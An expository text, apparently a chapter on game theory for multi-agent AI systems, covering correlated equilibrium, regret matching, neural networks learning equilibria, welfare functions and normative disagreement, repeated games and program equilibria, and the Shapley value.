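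Finding the Nash equilibria instead requires adding the condition that the agents choose independently, which here means p(YY)·p(PP) = p(YP)·p(PY). This equation multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear program. The extra condition makes the search hard in large games, though not in one this small.

The designer chooses the objective. With A's payoff alone as the objective, the program would assign "push" to A and "yield" to B every time. Maximising the total payoff avoids that, but it assumes that both agents' payoffs are measured in the same unit.

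### When the table gets too large

With *n* agents and *m* actions each, the program has mⁿ unknowns, one for each joint action. For sixteen agents choosing among ten tasks, it has only 1,440 obedience inequalities but 10¹⁶ unknowns, which is far more than standard software can handle.

Many large games can be described compactly. If a hundred agents have two actions each and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, 1,600 numbers describe the whole game. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed that a correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for many such games, but that finding the best one is often NP-hard.

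In games with several stages, finding the best correlated equilibrium can also be harder than finding any one. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm consider a version in which the device sends each recommendation only when the agent has to act. A polynomial-time algorithm finds one such equilibrium, but finding the best is NP-hard. They attribute the difficulty to the device's limited memory, because when it advises an agent, it knows only its exchanges with that agent. If the device can also receive messages from all the agents and remember them, the best equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

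However, agents that can send messages can also lie. In one test game, based on smuggling and inspection, the best total payoff was 10 when agents could withhold information but not falsify it, and 0.82 when they could lie. In a ride-sharing game, the ability to lie reduced the total much less. A device with memory reached 9.62 after 0.16 seconds of computing if agents couldn't lie, and 9.59 after about three minutes if they could. The device without memory reached 9.37 after twelve and a half minutes. These results give designers a good reason to have agents prove what they report, for example with signed logs.

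Im and colleagues shrink the problem in another way. Their airport coordinator uses a *chance-constrained correlated equilibrium*, which adds the safety margins described earlier to the obedience inequalities. The problem is still a linear program, but with nine aircraft to choose among, solving the full program took longer than the four minutes available for each decision.

The reduced method first looks for pure Nash equilibria that meet the safety margin, and then chooses how often to use each one. Any such mixture is a correlated equilibrium, because the set of correlated equilibria is convex. In simulations with up to fourteen aircraft, the method took well under four minutes. Delays were slightly longer than with the full program, but in heavy traffic they were shorter than under the current first-come-first-served practice. Airlines also less often had reason to deviate than under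 the full program.

Considering only mixtures of pure equilibria can miss better outcomes. A coordinator that minimises total delay can pick the single best pure equilibrium, because a weighted average of delays can't be lower than the lowest of them. In Chicken, this gives a total payoff of 9 instead of 10.5, because the method never considers having both agents yield. Some games have no pure equilibrium, and Im and colleagues leave these for future work. They also found the pure equilibria by checking every joint action. Fourteen aircraft allow only 16,384 joint actions, so the tests don't show that the search would stay manageable with hundreds of aircraft.

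### Learning from regret

Agents can also approach a correlated equilibrium without a coordinator, by playing the same game many times and paying attention to regret. An agent's *external regret* is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, if it had played one fixed action throughout. After *T* rounds it is

max over a′ of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ)],

where aᵢᵗ is what agent *i* did in round *t* and a₋ᵢᵗ is what the others did.

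*Swap regret* allows more specific second thoughts, such as "whenever I yielded, I should have pushed". For each pair of actions, let

Rᵢ(a → a′) = (1/T) Σ [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ)],

with the sum running only over the rounds in which *i* played *a*. Swap regret takes the best replacement for each action and adds up the gains. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where both players always show the same sign, neither has any external regret if each sign comes up a third of the time. Both have swap regret, though, because each could have won every round by switching to the sign that beats its own.

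The record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every agent's external regret falls to zero, and the set of correlated equilibria if every agent's swap regret falls to zero. Sampat's student dissertation, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (2026), credits the swap-regret result to Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000).

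The main achievement was finding rules that make regret vanish, since the link to correlated equilibrium follows mostly from the definitions. Let p(a) be the share of past rounds in which the joint action *a* occurred. Rᵢ(a → a′) is then the left side of an obedience inequality with its sign reversed. If no swap would have helped any agent, p satisfies all the obedience inequalities, so p is a correlated equilibrium. Drawing a past round at random and telling each agent only its own action from that round would serve as the correlating device.

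### Three rounds of regret matching

Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, *regret matching*, an agent calculates after each round its regret for not having played each alternative in every round where it chose the action it just played. It then switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to that alternative's regret, if positive, and otherwise repeats the action. In the example below, the probability is the regret divided by 4. Both agents start by yielding, and the last two columns follow from the rule.

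| Round | A | B | Payoffs | A's regret for its action | B's regret for its action | Chance A switches | Chance B switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yield | yield | 6, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | push | yield | 7, 2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | push | yield | 7, 2 | −2/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

After round 1, each agent sees that pushing would have earned it 7 instead of 6. In this run, A happens to switch to pushing in round 2, while B yields again. Pushing would have gained B 1 in round 1 and lost it 2 in round 2, so its average regret for not pushing is −1/2. Yielding in round 2 would have lost A 1, so its average regret over the two rounds is also −1/2. Neither agent has a reason to switch, and further rounds give them even less reason, so A gets 7 and B gets 2 from then on.

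Which agent earned more was a matter of chance. Each had a 3/16 probability of being the only one to switch. There was a 9/16 probability that neither would switch and a 1/16 probability that both would, crashing the database. The log approaches a correlated equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but the agents earn 9 in total, compared with 10.5 under the linear program. The rule does not steer them towards a fair or efficient outcome.

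In this run, the agents' behaviour also settled, but the theorem covers only the log. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, the log can approach an even split among the four outcomes while the players keep changing how they play. A monitor that tracked only long-run averages could miss these changes.

Regret matching suits agents with different owners because each agent needs to know its own payoffs and what the others have done, but not what the others want. Reaching a Nash equilibrium is harder. Hart and Mas-Colell later proved that, within a broad class of learning rules that ignore the other players' payoffs, none can do so in every game.

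Earlier research on multi-stage games computed equilibria during learning. *Q-learning* estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. With several agents, these estimates form a payoff table for every situation. Nash-Q updates the estimates at each step using the payoffs from a Nash equilibrium of that table. Finding this equilibrium is potentially hard, and agents that pick different equilibria can end up with mismatched estimates. Greenwald and Hall's Correlated-Q (2003) instead uses a correlated equilibrium, which it can find with a linear program and select by a stated objective, such as total payoff. Both methods require agents to observe one another's rewards, which is reasonable within one company but much less so between competitors.

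### Which equilibrium trained networks reach

Some games have an equilibrium that is better for everyone but riskier to aim for. Suppose two agents can exchange data in a new format or an old one. Each gets 5 if both use the new format. An agent that uses the new format alone gets 0, and an agent that uses the old format gets 3 whatever the other does. It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to use the new format, and another for both to use the old one. The first is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that it is better for both agents. But an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to use either format expects 2.5 from the new one and 3 from the old.

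Harsanyi and Selten's idea of *risk dominance* captures this caution. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose if only they deviated. Here "both new" scores 2 · 2 = 4 and "both old" scores 3 · 3 = 9, so "both old" is risk-dominant. In Chicken, the two pure equilibria tie at 2, so the rule selects the mixed equilibrium, in which the database crashes one time in nine.

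In *Deep Learning to Play Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) tested which equilibria neural networks learn to play. They trained one network as the row player and another as the column player on over a billion randomly generated games. Each network took both players' payoffs as input, output a mixed strategy, and adjusted its parameters to reduce its regret against the other's strategy. On 131,072 new games of each size, the pair came very close to Nash equilibrium. The larger of the two regrets, normalised by payoffs, averaged 0.001 in two-by-two games (0.259 for random play) and 0.012 in three-by-three games (0.213 for random play).

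This doesn't contradict the hardness results, since the games were tiny and the networks only approximated equilibrium. The limit on learning rules that ignore the other player's payoffs didn't apply either, because each network saw those payoffs. The networks did much worse on unfamiliar games when they trained on a narrower set. When the researchers left out of training most games with several equilibria or only a mixed one, as well as others with certain dominant actions, average regret rose to 0.206.

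When a game had several equilibria, the networks chose the risk-dominant one in 99% of two-by-two games and about 76% of three-by-three games, according to a revised version of the paper. (The first version's figure for three-by-three games was roughly 80%, which Sampat gives as the result for coordination games in general.) In two-by-two games where a different equilibrium was better for both players, the networks still chose the safer, risk-dominant one 98% of the time and the better one less than 2% of the time. In three-by-three games of this kind, they chose the better one 29% of the time.

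Sampat tried to remove this caution by first training networks on two million games like the data-format example, until they chose the better equilibrium in 99.5% of test cases. The networks then trained on three million random games, and early in that stage the figure fell to zero. They switched to the risk-dominant equilibrium in some games and to mixed strategies in others. The final networks were still far from equilibrium, with average regret of 0.14, so some of the mixed play may reflect too little training. Even so, the collapse suggests that the effects of early training on cooperative examples may not survive later training on other games.

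### Training networks to use a signal

Sampat also gave each network a private recommendation along with the payoffs. Networks trained to reduce ordinary regret ignored it. Two networks that play a Nash equilibrium regardless of the recommendation already have zero regret, so this training doesn't push them to use it. Neither making the recommendation a larger part of the input nor combining it with the payoffs so that a network could not process one without the other helped, and the success rate on new games was 0% in both cases. Starting the training with games in which following the recommendation was especially beneficial raised the rate to 43%.

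Sampat then changed the objective to what the dissertation calls obedience or swap regret, which measures how much an agent could gain by departing from the recommended action. Across 100 checks during training, the networks used their recommendations correctly in 79% of new games on average, with a range of 68% to 90%.

Ordinary swap regret can't explain the improvement. Agents that ignore their messages and play a Nash equilibrium also have no swap regret, because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Sampat's formula evaluates the recommended action rather than the one the agent chooses, so an agent could disobey every message and still have zero regret if its partner's behaviour made the recommended action a best response. This may be why the measured regret was already zero at the first check, while about a fifth of games continued to fail.

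The signal was also easier to use than the one in Chicken. In Sampat's formal definition, the signal always recommends the joint action with the highest total payoff, which the networks could have computed from the payoffs they were given. The private device for Chicken would be a harder test, because its recommendations are random and it works only if each agent stays uncertain about the other's recommendation.

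## What equilibrium leaves unsettled when values conflict

An equilibrium can give every agent a poor result, and a game can have several equilibria that each favour a different agent. Conflicting values make both problems more likely, but agents can do badly even when they agree on almost everything, as in one example below.

### Why advice cannot produce cooperation

In the earlier web-service game, each agent gets 3 if both use the service lightly and 1 if both use it heavily, but an agent always gets 1 more from heavy use than from light use, whatever the other does. A game with these payoffs is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the standard example of a social dilemma. If the agents play only once, no correlating device can get either of them to cooperate by using the service lightly.

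The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that action *b* strictly dominates action *d* for player *i*, so that *b* pays *i* more than *d* for every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. In a correlated equilibrium, *i* must not gain by switching to *b* when the device recommends *d*:

Σ p(d, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(d, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Every bracketed term is negative and no probability is, so the sum can reach zero only if p(d, a₋ᵢ) = 0 for every a₋ᵢ. This means the device never recommends *d*. In the web-service game, the inequality for A's "light use" is −p(light, light) − p(light, heavy) ≥ 0, so both probabilities must be zero. The same holds for B, so both agents use the service heavily every time.

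The proof also works when a mixture of actions dominates an action that no single alternative does. Each action in the mixture has its own obedience inequality, and averaging these inequalities, weighted by the mixture's probabilities, gives the same contradiction. We can then delete the dominated action, and any action that is dominated in the smaller game must also have probability zero.

Coarse correlated equilibrium can escape this limit, because agents commit before they hear their recommendations. In the three-by-three game by Moulin and Vial that Forges and Ray discuss, one player's third action gives it a payoff of 1, 0 or 2, depending on the other player's choice, while its first action gives 3, 1 or 4. The first action strictly dominates the third, yet the coarse device recommends the third one time in three. The player accepts this because it must accept or refuse the device as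 a whole. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, always defecting is better than accepting any device that ever recommends cooperation.

One objection to the obedience inequalities is that they hold the other agents' behaviour fixed while one agent considers switching, even when the agents are near-copies. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that when an agent faces a near-copy of itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. *Evidential decision theory* counts this evidence and recommends cooperating, while *causal decision theory* recommends defecting because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, but Conitzer and Oesterheld find little in their work that would help someone build a learning agent that follows evidential decision theory. The argument for cooperating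 is also much weaker for agents from rival developers, whose choices are less closely linked.

### Two players with opposed interests

The earlier claim that correlation can't help either side of a two-player zero-sum game also has a short proof. Suppose an attacker tries to break into one of two servers while a defender guards one of them. The attacker gains 3 for breaking into server 1 and 1 for breaking into server 2, but nothing if the defender is guarding the server it chose. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

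If the attacker tries server 1 a quarter of the time, its expected payoff is ¾ whichever server the defender guards. If the defender guards server 1 three quarters of the time, the attacker's expected payoff is ¾ whichever server it tries. So ¾ is the game's *minimax value*, the average payoff that the attacker can guarantee itself and that the defender can stop it from exceeding.

Suppose a third party now sends the attacker and the defender correlated recommendations. Call the minimax value *v* and the attacker's expected payoff under some correlated equilibrium *e*. The attacker could ignore its recommendations and play the strategy that guarantees *v*. Since ignoring recommendations is never an improvement in a correlated equilibrium, *e* must be at least *v*. The defender could likewise ignore its recommendations and hold the attacker to *v*, so *e* can't be more than *v* either. *Correlated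 optimin* (Seven, 2026) reaches the same result by a different route. The argument given here needs only the coarse condition, so committing to the device in advance wouldn't help.

The limit depends on there being two players. Suppose two agents each carry half of a password along one of two routes. They succeed only if they both take the same route while an interceptor watches the other one. If they flip separate coins to choose their routes, they succeed a quarter of the time. If they share a coin that the interceptor can't see, they succeed half the time.

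When players' interests are only partly opposed, insisting on equilibrium can leave both with lower payoffs. Seven describes a two-by-two game whose only correlated equilibrium gives the players ½ and ⅔. Another lottery over the same outcomes gives them 8/15 and 7/10. Player 2 would gain by disobeying one of its recommendations, but player 1 would still get 8/15. Seven proposes judging plans by the payoffs players are still guaranteed after such deviations. However, this guarantee does not cover player 1's response. If player 1 expected player 2 to disobey, it would have a reason to change its own behaviour, and the plan could break down.

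### Whose favourite to choose

Many games have several stable equilibria, and the difficulty is choosing among them. Suppose two companies' agents must each pick a time slot for a joint job, which fails if they pick different slots. Company 1 prefers the morning and company 2 prefers the evening. Game theorists call this game *Battle of the Sexes*, after a story about a couple choosing an evening out.

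| | 2: morning | 2: evening |
|---|---|---|
| **1: morning** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1: evening** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If a public signal picks the morning with probability *p*, neither agent gains by ignoring it, so every value of *p* from 0 to 1 gives a correlated equilibrium. Player 1 expects 1 + *p* and player 2 expects 2 − *p*. Raising *p* helps one and hurts the other, so no value Pareto-dominates another. If the agents instead randomise independently, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, each expects only ⅔. Both would prefer any *p* to that, but the definition of equilibrium provides no basis for choosing among them.

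A *welfare function* fills this gap by giving each outcome a single score based on everyone's payoffs. The score could be the sum of the payoffs or the smaller payoff. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which here is zero. With the payoffs in the table, *p* = ½ maximises all three scores. The sum is 3 for every *p*, while the smaller payoff and the product are highest only at *p* = ½.

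Multiplying player 1's payoffs by ten doesn't change its preferences, its best responses or the equilibria, but the rules now give different results from each other.

| Rule | Score to maximise | Chosen *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 12 + 9*p* | 1 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 10(1 + *p*)(2 − *p*) | ½ |
| Smaller payoff | 2 − *p* | 0 |

The sum rule always selects the morning, because it treats one unit of player 1's payoff as equal in value to one unit of player 2's, so player 1's preference now counts ten times as much. Maximising the smaller payoff always selects the evening. That rule assumes we can tell which player is worse off, and player 2, with at most 2, now looks worse off than player 1, with at least 10. The Nash solution depends on neither assumption. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies the product by ten for every *p*, so the best *p* does not change.

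Which of these is right depends on what the factor of ten means. If company 1 has only switched from reporting dollars to reporting dimes, the allocation should not change, and only the Nash solution leaves it unchanged. But suppose the morning slot really matters ten times as much to company 1, perhaps because a hospital is waiting for the results. The Nash solution still splits the slots evenly, which seems a poor answer if we have grounds for that comparison.

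The Nash solution also favours whoever has the better fallback. With the original payoffs, suppose player 1 could get 1 elsewhere if the talks failed. The product of gains becomes *p*(2 − *p*), and the solution moves to *p* = 1. Each rule therefore gives agents a reason to misreport. An agent can gain by exaggerating how much it cares under the sum rule, by exaggerating its alternatives under the Nash solution, and by understating all its payoffs under the rule that favours whoever has less.

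*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules with a fourth, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, which gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. This rule also gives ½ here, and changing the units in which a player's gains are measured doesn't affect the outcome. But adding an option that nobody ends up using can change its result. Under the Nash solution, improving the available outcomes can leave one player worse off. None of the four rules has all the properties compared, so reasonable companies could choose different rules.

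### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues call a game a *bargaining problem* if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the principals disagree about which is best. A fair public coin is the obvious answer in a symmetric bargaining problem, such as the original scheduling game, because it satisfies every welfare function that treats the players impartially. In asymmetric games, no single answer satisfies all of these functions.

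The main example in Stastny and colleagues' paper has two coordinated outcomes, one giving the two agents payoffs of 4 and 1, the other giving them 2 each. The first has the larger sum and the second has the larger minimum. A fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two agents' expected payoffs. If two companies train their agents separately on different welfare functions, the result is what the paper calls *normative disagreement*. Each agent aims for an outcome that its developer can defend as fair, and both may get nothing.

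To test this, they trained agents with two methods that usually lead to cooperation. In the first, an agent considers how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. In the second, a version of tit-for-tat, an agent follows a policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from it. The agents then played with partners from separate training runs. They usually cooperated in two social dilemmas, where only one outcome counts as cooperation. In two asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same welfare function and much worse with partners trained on a different one.

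In one of the bargaining games, an agent that acts fairly can be mistaken for a defector. Two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They earn the highest total by picking up certain coins together, but this benefits one agent more, so an agent that cares about equality expects the disadvantaged one to occasionally take an extra coin for itself. Some tit-for-tat agents treated these moves as defection and punished them.

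Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the partner seems to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set, and it punishes only real defection. In the repeated version of the main example, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

However, a flexible agent, which accepts either rule, ends up following the rule of a stubborn partner, which accepts only one. Each company therefore does best with a stubborn agent if the other company's agent is flexible, but two stubborn agents with different rules fail. Choosing how flexible to make an agent resembles a game of Chicken between the companies. These experiments also gave every agent full knowledge of the other's rewards, which competitors rarely have.

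Agreeing on a welfare function isn't enough if the companies then build their agents separately. In the original scheduling game, suppose both companies agree to maximise the sum, but one trains an agent that always chooses the morning and the other trains one that always chooses the evening. Either agent would reach the maximum total of 3 with a copy of itself, but together they get 0. Agreeing to take equal turns doesn't fix this, because if one agent starts with the morning and the other with the evening, they miss each other in every round. The companies need to agree on the exact convention, or at least test their agents together before release.

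They may also need to agree on how their agents form beliefs. Suppose an agent's payoff falls by 2 if it gives in to a threat and by 10 if the threat is carried out. The agent should give in if it thinks the probability that the threat is real is above 20%. If it estimates 10% but the threatening agent expects it to estimate 30%, the threatening agent may commit to the threat, expecting it to succeed, and then have to carry it out. This is the common-prior problem again, but here a mistake does much more harm.

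### Almost aligned agents with a terrible equilibrium

Agents can fail badly even when they want nearly the same thing. In an example by Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality *q* is the lower of the two levels, and people want *q* to be as high as possible. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, 2 if the levels are equal, and nothing if it chose the higher one.

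Every payoff is therefore within 4 points of what people want. If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10, while the other's payoff falls to 6. The other agent's best response is to drop to 5, which gives it 9, and the agents keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 2 each. An agent that then raised its level alone would lose its bonus without improving the service, so neither does.

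Both agents choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. Choosing 6 gives a higher payoff than choosing 7 if the other agent chooses 6 or 7, and the same payoff otherwise. A mixed strategy that almost always chooses 6 and occasionally chooses a lower number is therefore better than 7 whatever the other agent chooses. By the earlier proof, 7 has probability zero in any correlated equilibrium, and the same argument then rules out 6, 5 and so on down to 1, so a correlating device doesn't help. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that use only an agent's own payoff would also end up at 0.

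The agents can be aligned even more closely without improving the result. With levels from 0 to 1,000 and the same bonus, each payoff differs from *q* by at most 0.4% of the scale, but the agents still undercut each other until both choose 0. Whether undercutting pays off depends on the size of one step relative to the bonus. Undercutting by one level lowers quality by 1 and adds 2 to an agent's bonus. If the full bonus were 1, undercutting would add only ½, and both agents choosing 7 would be an equilibrium. But so would both choosing any other level, which brings back the selection problem. A designer who can't remove the bonus could make the steps larger. If the only levels were 0 and 7, undercutting a partner who chose 7 would reduce an agent's payoff from 9 to 4.

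Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the same game could describe two agents that are each perfectly aligned with one of two groups of people with slightly different aims. In either case, checking each agent's values separately would not reveal the problem.

### Values that do not reduce to one number

So far, each agent's payoff has been a single number. But a hospital's scheduling agent may have two objectives, such as short waiting times and patient privacy, and no rule for how much of one to give up for the other. Game theorists can represent this with a *vector payoff*, a list with one number for each objective. According to *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (2018), Blackwell and Shapley introduced games with vector payoffs in the late 1950s.

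In a *Pareto-Nash equilibrium*, agents choose their strategies independently, and no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing only its own strategy without worsening another of its objectives. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. Each controller balances the number of cars it lets through against fairness between queues, and what it can achieve depends on the traffic its neighbour sends.

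This condition can be very weak. Suppose the numbers in the web-service table are jobs finished per minute, and each agent has two objectives, its own jobs and the other agent's. When an agent switches from light to heavy use, it always finishes 1 more job per minute and the other agent finishes 3 fewer. Neither action is better on both objectives, so all four joint actions are Pareto-Nash equilibria.

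Weighting the objectives gives a definite answer. If an agent puts weight *w* on its own jobs and 1 − *w* on the other's, it prefers light use when 3(1 − *w*) > *w*, or *w* < ¾. Two agents with weights below ¾ both use the service lightly, and two with weights above ¾ both use it heavily. If only one agent's weight is above ¾, that agent uses the service heavily while the one below ¾ uses it lightly.

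Shapley proved a general version of this link in 1959, as *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) recounts, and Lin and colleagues extend it to games with many stages. The Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the games obtained by giving each agent's objectives positive weights. At least one therefore always exists, and ordinary methods for finding Nash equilibria can find it. But which equilibrium they find depends on the weights, and the theorem provides no rule for choosing them. The weights also need not describe an agent's real values. If an agent refuses to trade privacy for speed at any rate, some weights will still reproduce a given equilibrium, even though the agent would reject them as a general description of what it wants.

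The idea extends to agents that receive recommendations from a correlating device. In a *Pareto correlated equilibrium*, no agent that has heard its recommendation can switch actions to improve its expected result on one objective without worsening its expected result on another. In the two-objective web-service game, every probability distribution over the four joint actions meets this condition. The device can therefore recommend light use to both agents after all, but it can just as well recommend any other joint action.

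Lin and colleagues also deal with weights that designers don't know in advance or that change, such as between rush hour and night. Their agents first explore without any weights, and the designer can then compute an approximate equilibrium for whichever weights apply. This equilibrium meets a weaker standard, under which no agent can improve all its objectives at once by more than a small margin. The method is useful for a city that runs every traffic light, but when agents have different owners, someone still has to decide whose weights to use.

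### Stability, repetition and commitment

It would be unfair to criticise equilibrium for failing to deliver justice. Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from rational choice, without reference to what anyone deserves, and Nash treated bargaining in a separate paper. On this view, the terrible equilibrium in the quality game is a useful warning that the designer should change the game. This defence works well when there is one equilibrium. When there are many, the theory's prediction is also weak, because it doesn't specify which one the agents will play.

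The best-known way to change a game is to repeat it. Suppose the two web-service agents play repeatedly, and each values the next round at a fraction γ of the current one. Under the *grim trigger* strategy, an agent uses the service lightly until either agent uses it heavily, and then uses it heavily forever. Against this strategy, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), because the agent gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when γ is ⅓ or more. The earlier proof no longer applies, because an agent now chooses a plan for all future rounds, and always defecting does not dominate every other plan.

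The *folk theorem*, a family of results, generalises this. If players care enough about the future, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the web-service game, an agent can always secure 1 by using the service heavily, so equilibria can give the two agents almost any achievable pair of average payoffs above 1.

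Some of these equilibria are very one-sided. In one, both agents use the service lightly in odd rounds, and in even rounds A uses it heavily while B uses it lightly. A averages 3.5 per round and B averages 1.5. If both agents respond to any departure by using the service heavily forever, B does better to comply as long as γ is at least about 0.77. Heavy use by both in every round is also an equilibrium.

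Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but enlarges the selection problem, because the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria where the one-shot game had one. Agents can also hold each other to different deals. Suppose A's developer trained it on the one-sided deal and B's developer trained it on light use by both, each with a grim trigger. In round 2, A uses the service heavily, as its deal allows. B treats this as a betrayal and switches to heavy use from round 3 on. A's deal calls for light use by both in round 3, so A gets 0 in that round and then retaliates too. From round 4 on, both get 1.

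Conitzer and Oesterheld list further reasons not to rely on repetition. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation can also be brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, news of a defection spreads through a network, and a small change in conditions can take the group from full cooperation to none.

Enforceable commitment can help even in a single round. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma that arises entirely from a difference in values. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, because it also values the other's donation. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and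 the second gets 20,000.

If each fund hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code, both funds can do better. The simplest such program gives to the climate only if the other program is identical to it. A fund that changed its program would lose the other's cooperation, so the pair is in equilibrium. But a single extra line of code would end the cooperation, and two funds with different aims would probably have different code. Oesterheld's more robust program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The 1% chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

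Players can also give up harmful actions in small steps, each checking that the other has done the same before continuing. This can fail if a player would gain by stopping partway, and deciding whether a safe sequence of steps exists is NP-hard in general.

Such arrangements often leave the old equilibrium in place. Two programs that always clean their own streets are still in equilibrium, since neither fund can gain by changing only its own program. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four.

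## The Shapley value and what it assumes

When agents cooperate, someone has to decide how much credit each one gets for the result. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit by comparing what the whole team achieves with what smaller groups of its members could achieve.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose a planner P, a coder C and a tester T build a program, and a test suite scores the result. A *coalition* is any group of the agents, and the *coalition value* v(S) is the score that group S can reach on its own. Suppose the coder scores 40 alone, 70 with the planner and 60 with the tester, and all three together score 100. Any group without the coder scores 0 because it has no program.

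An agent's *marginal contribution* to a group is how much the score rises when the agent joins. The planner adds nothing to the tester, 30 to the coder, and 40 to the coder and tester together. The *Shapley value* is the average of an agent's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the team could assemble, which for three agents is six.

| Order of arrival | P adds | C adds | T adds |
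|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, T | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| P, T, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, P, T | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C, T, P | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| T, P, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| T, C, P | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **18.3** | **68.3** | **13.3** |

For a team N of *n* agents, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain agent *i*, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. The coder is the planner's only predecessor in one order of six, and both colleagues precede the planner in two. The planner therefore gets 30/6 + 40/3 = 18.3.

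A simpler measure is *leave-one-out credit*, the drop in the score when one agent leaves the full team. Here it is 40 for the planner, 100 for the coder and 30 for the tester. Each figure is correct for the loss of that one agent, but together they add up to 170, so they can't be used as shares of a score of 100. Leave-one-out credit can also be too low. If two agents can each do the whole job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

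The Shapley value measures how often an agent makes a difference, which may have little to do with the agent's size or effort. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5, and three more have one each. Any majority needs two of the three largest parties, so each of those three gets a third of the credit, including the one with 5 seats. The one-seat parties never change an outcome, so they get no credit.

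### The four axioms

Shapley did not start from orders of arrival. He looked for a rule that assigns one number to each player and satisfies some simple conditions, or *axioms*. In Serrano's version there are four:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to v(N), the value of the whole team.
- *Symmetry*: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- *Additivity*: if the values of two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.
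- *Dummy player*: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms, and it is the average in the table. The proof breaks a game into pieces, each of which produces a fixed amount if every member of a certain group is present. In the software team, the coder produces 40 alone, the planner and coder together add 30, the coder and tester add 20, and all three together add another 10. Within each piece, agents outside the group are dummies and get nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require the members to split the amount equally. The planner gets half of 30 and a third of 10, which is 18.3 again. By additivity, each agent's credit is the sum of its shares, and because every game breaks up in only one way, the axioms determine that credit uniquely.

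Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as fair. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. In practice, it lets a company compute credit for each job separately and add up the results. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that *strong monotonicity* can replace both additivity and the dummy axiom. Strong monotonicity requires that an agent's credit not fall if its marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same.

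The name "efficiency" can mislead, because the axiom only requires the credits to add up to the full team's score, even if a smaller team would score more. Suppose a coder scores 40 alone, a helper scores 0 alone, and the two score 30 together. The Shapley value gives the coder 35 and the helper −5, which add up to 30, but the company would do better to drop the helper. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's original theorem was about *superadditive* games, in which two separate groups together always score at least the sum of their separate scores.

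### Fair credit and the incentive to work

The axioms describe how to divide a result that already exists. If agents know the division rule in advance, it can also affect how much they produce.

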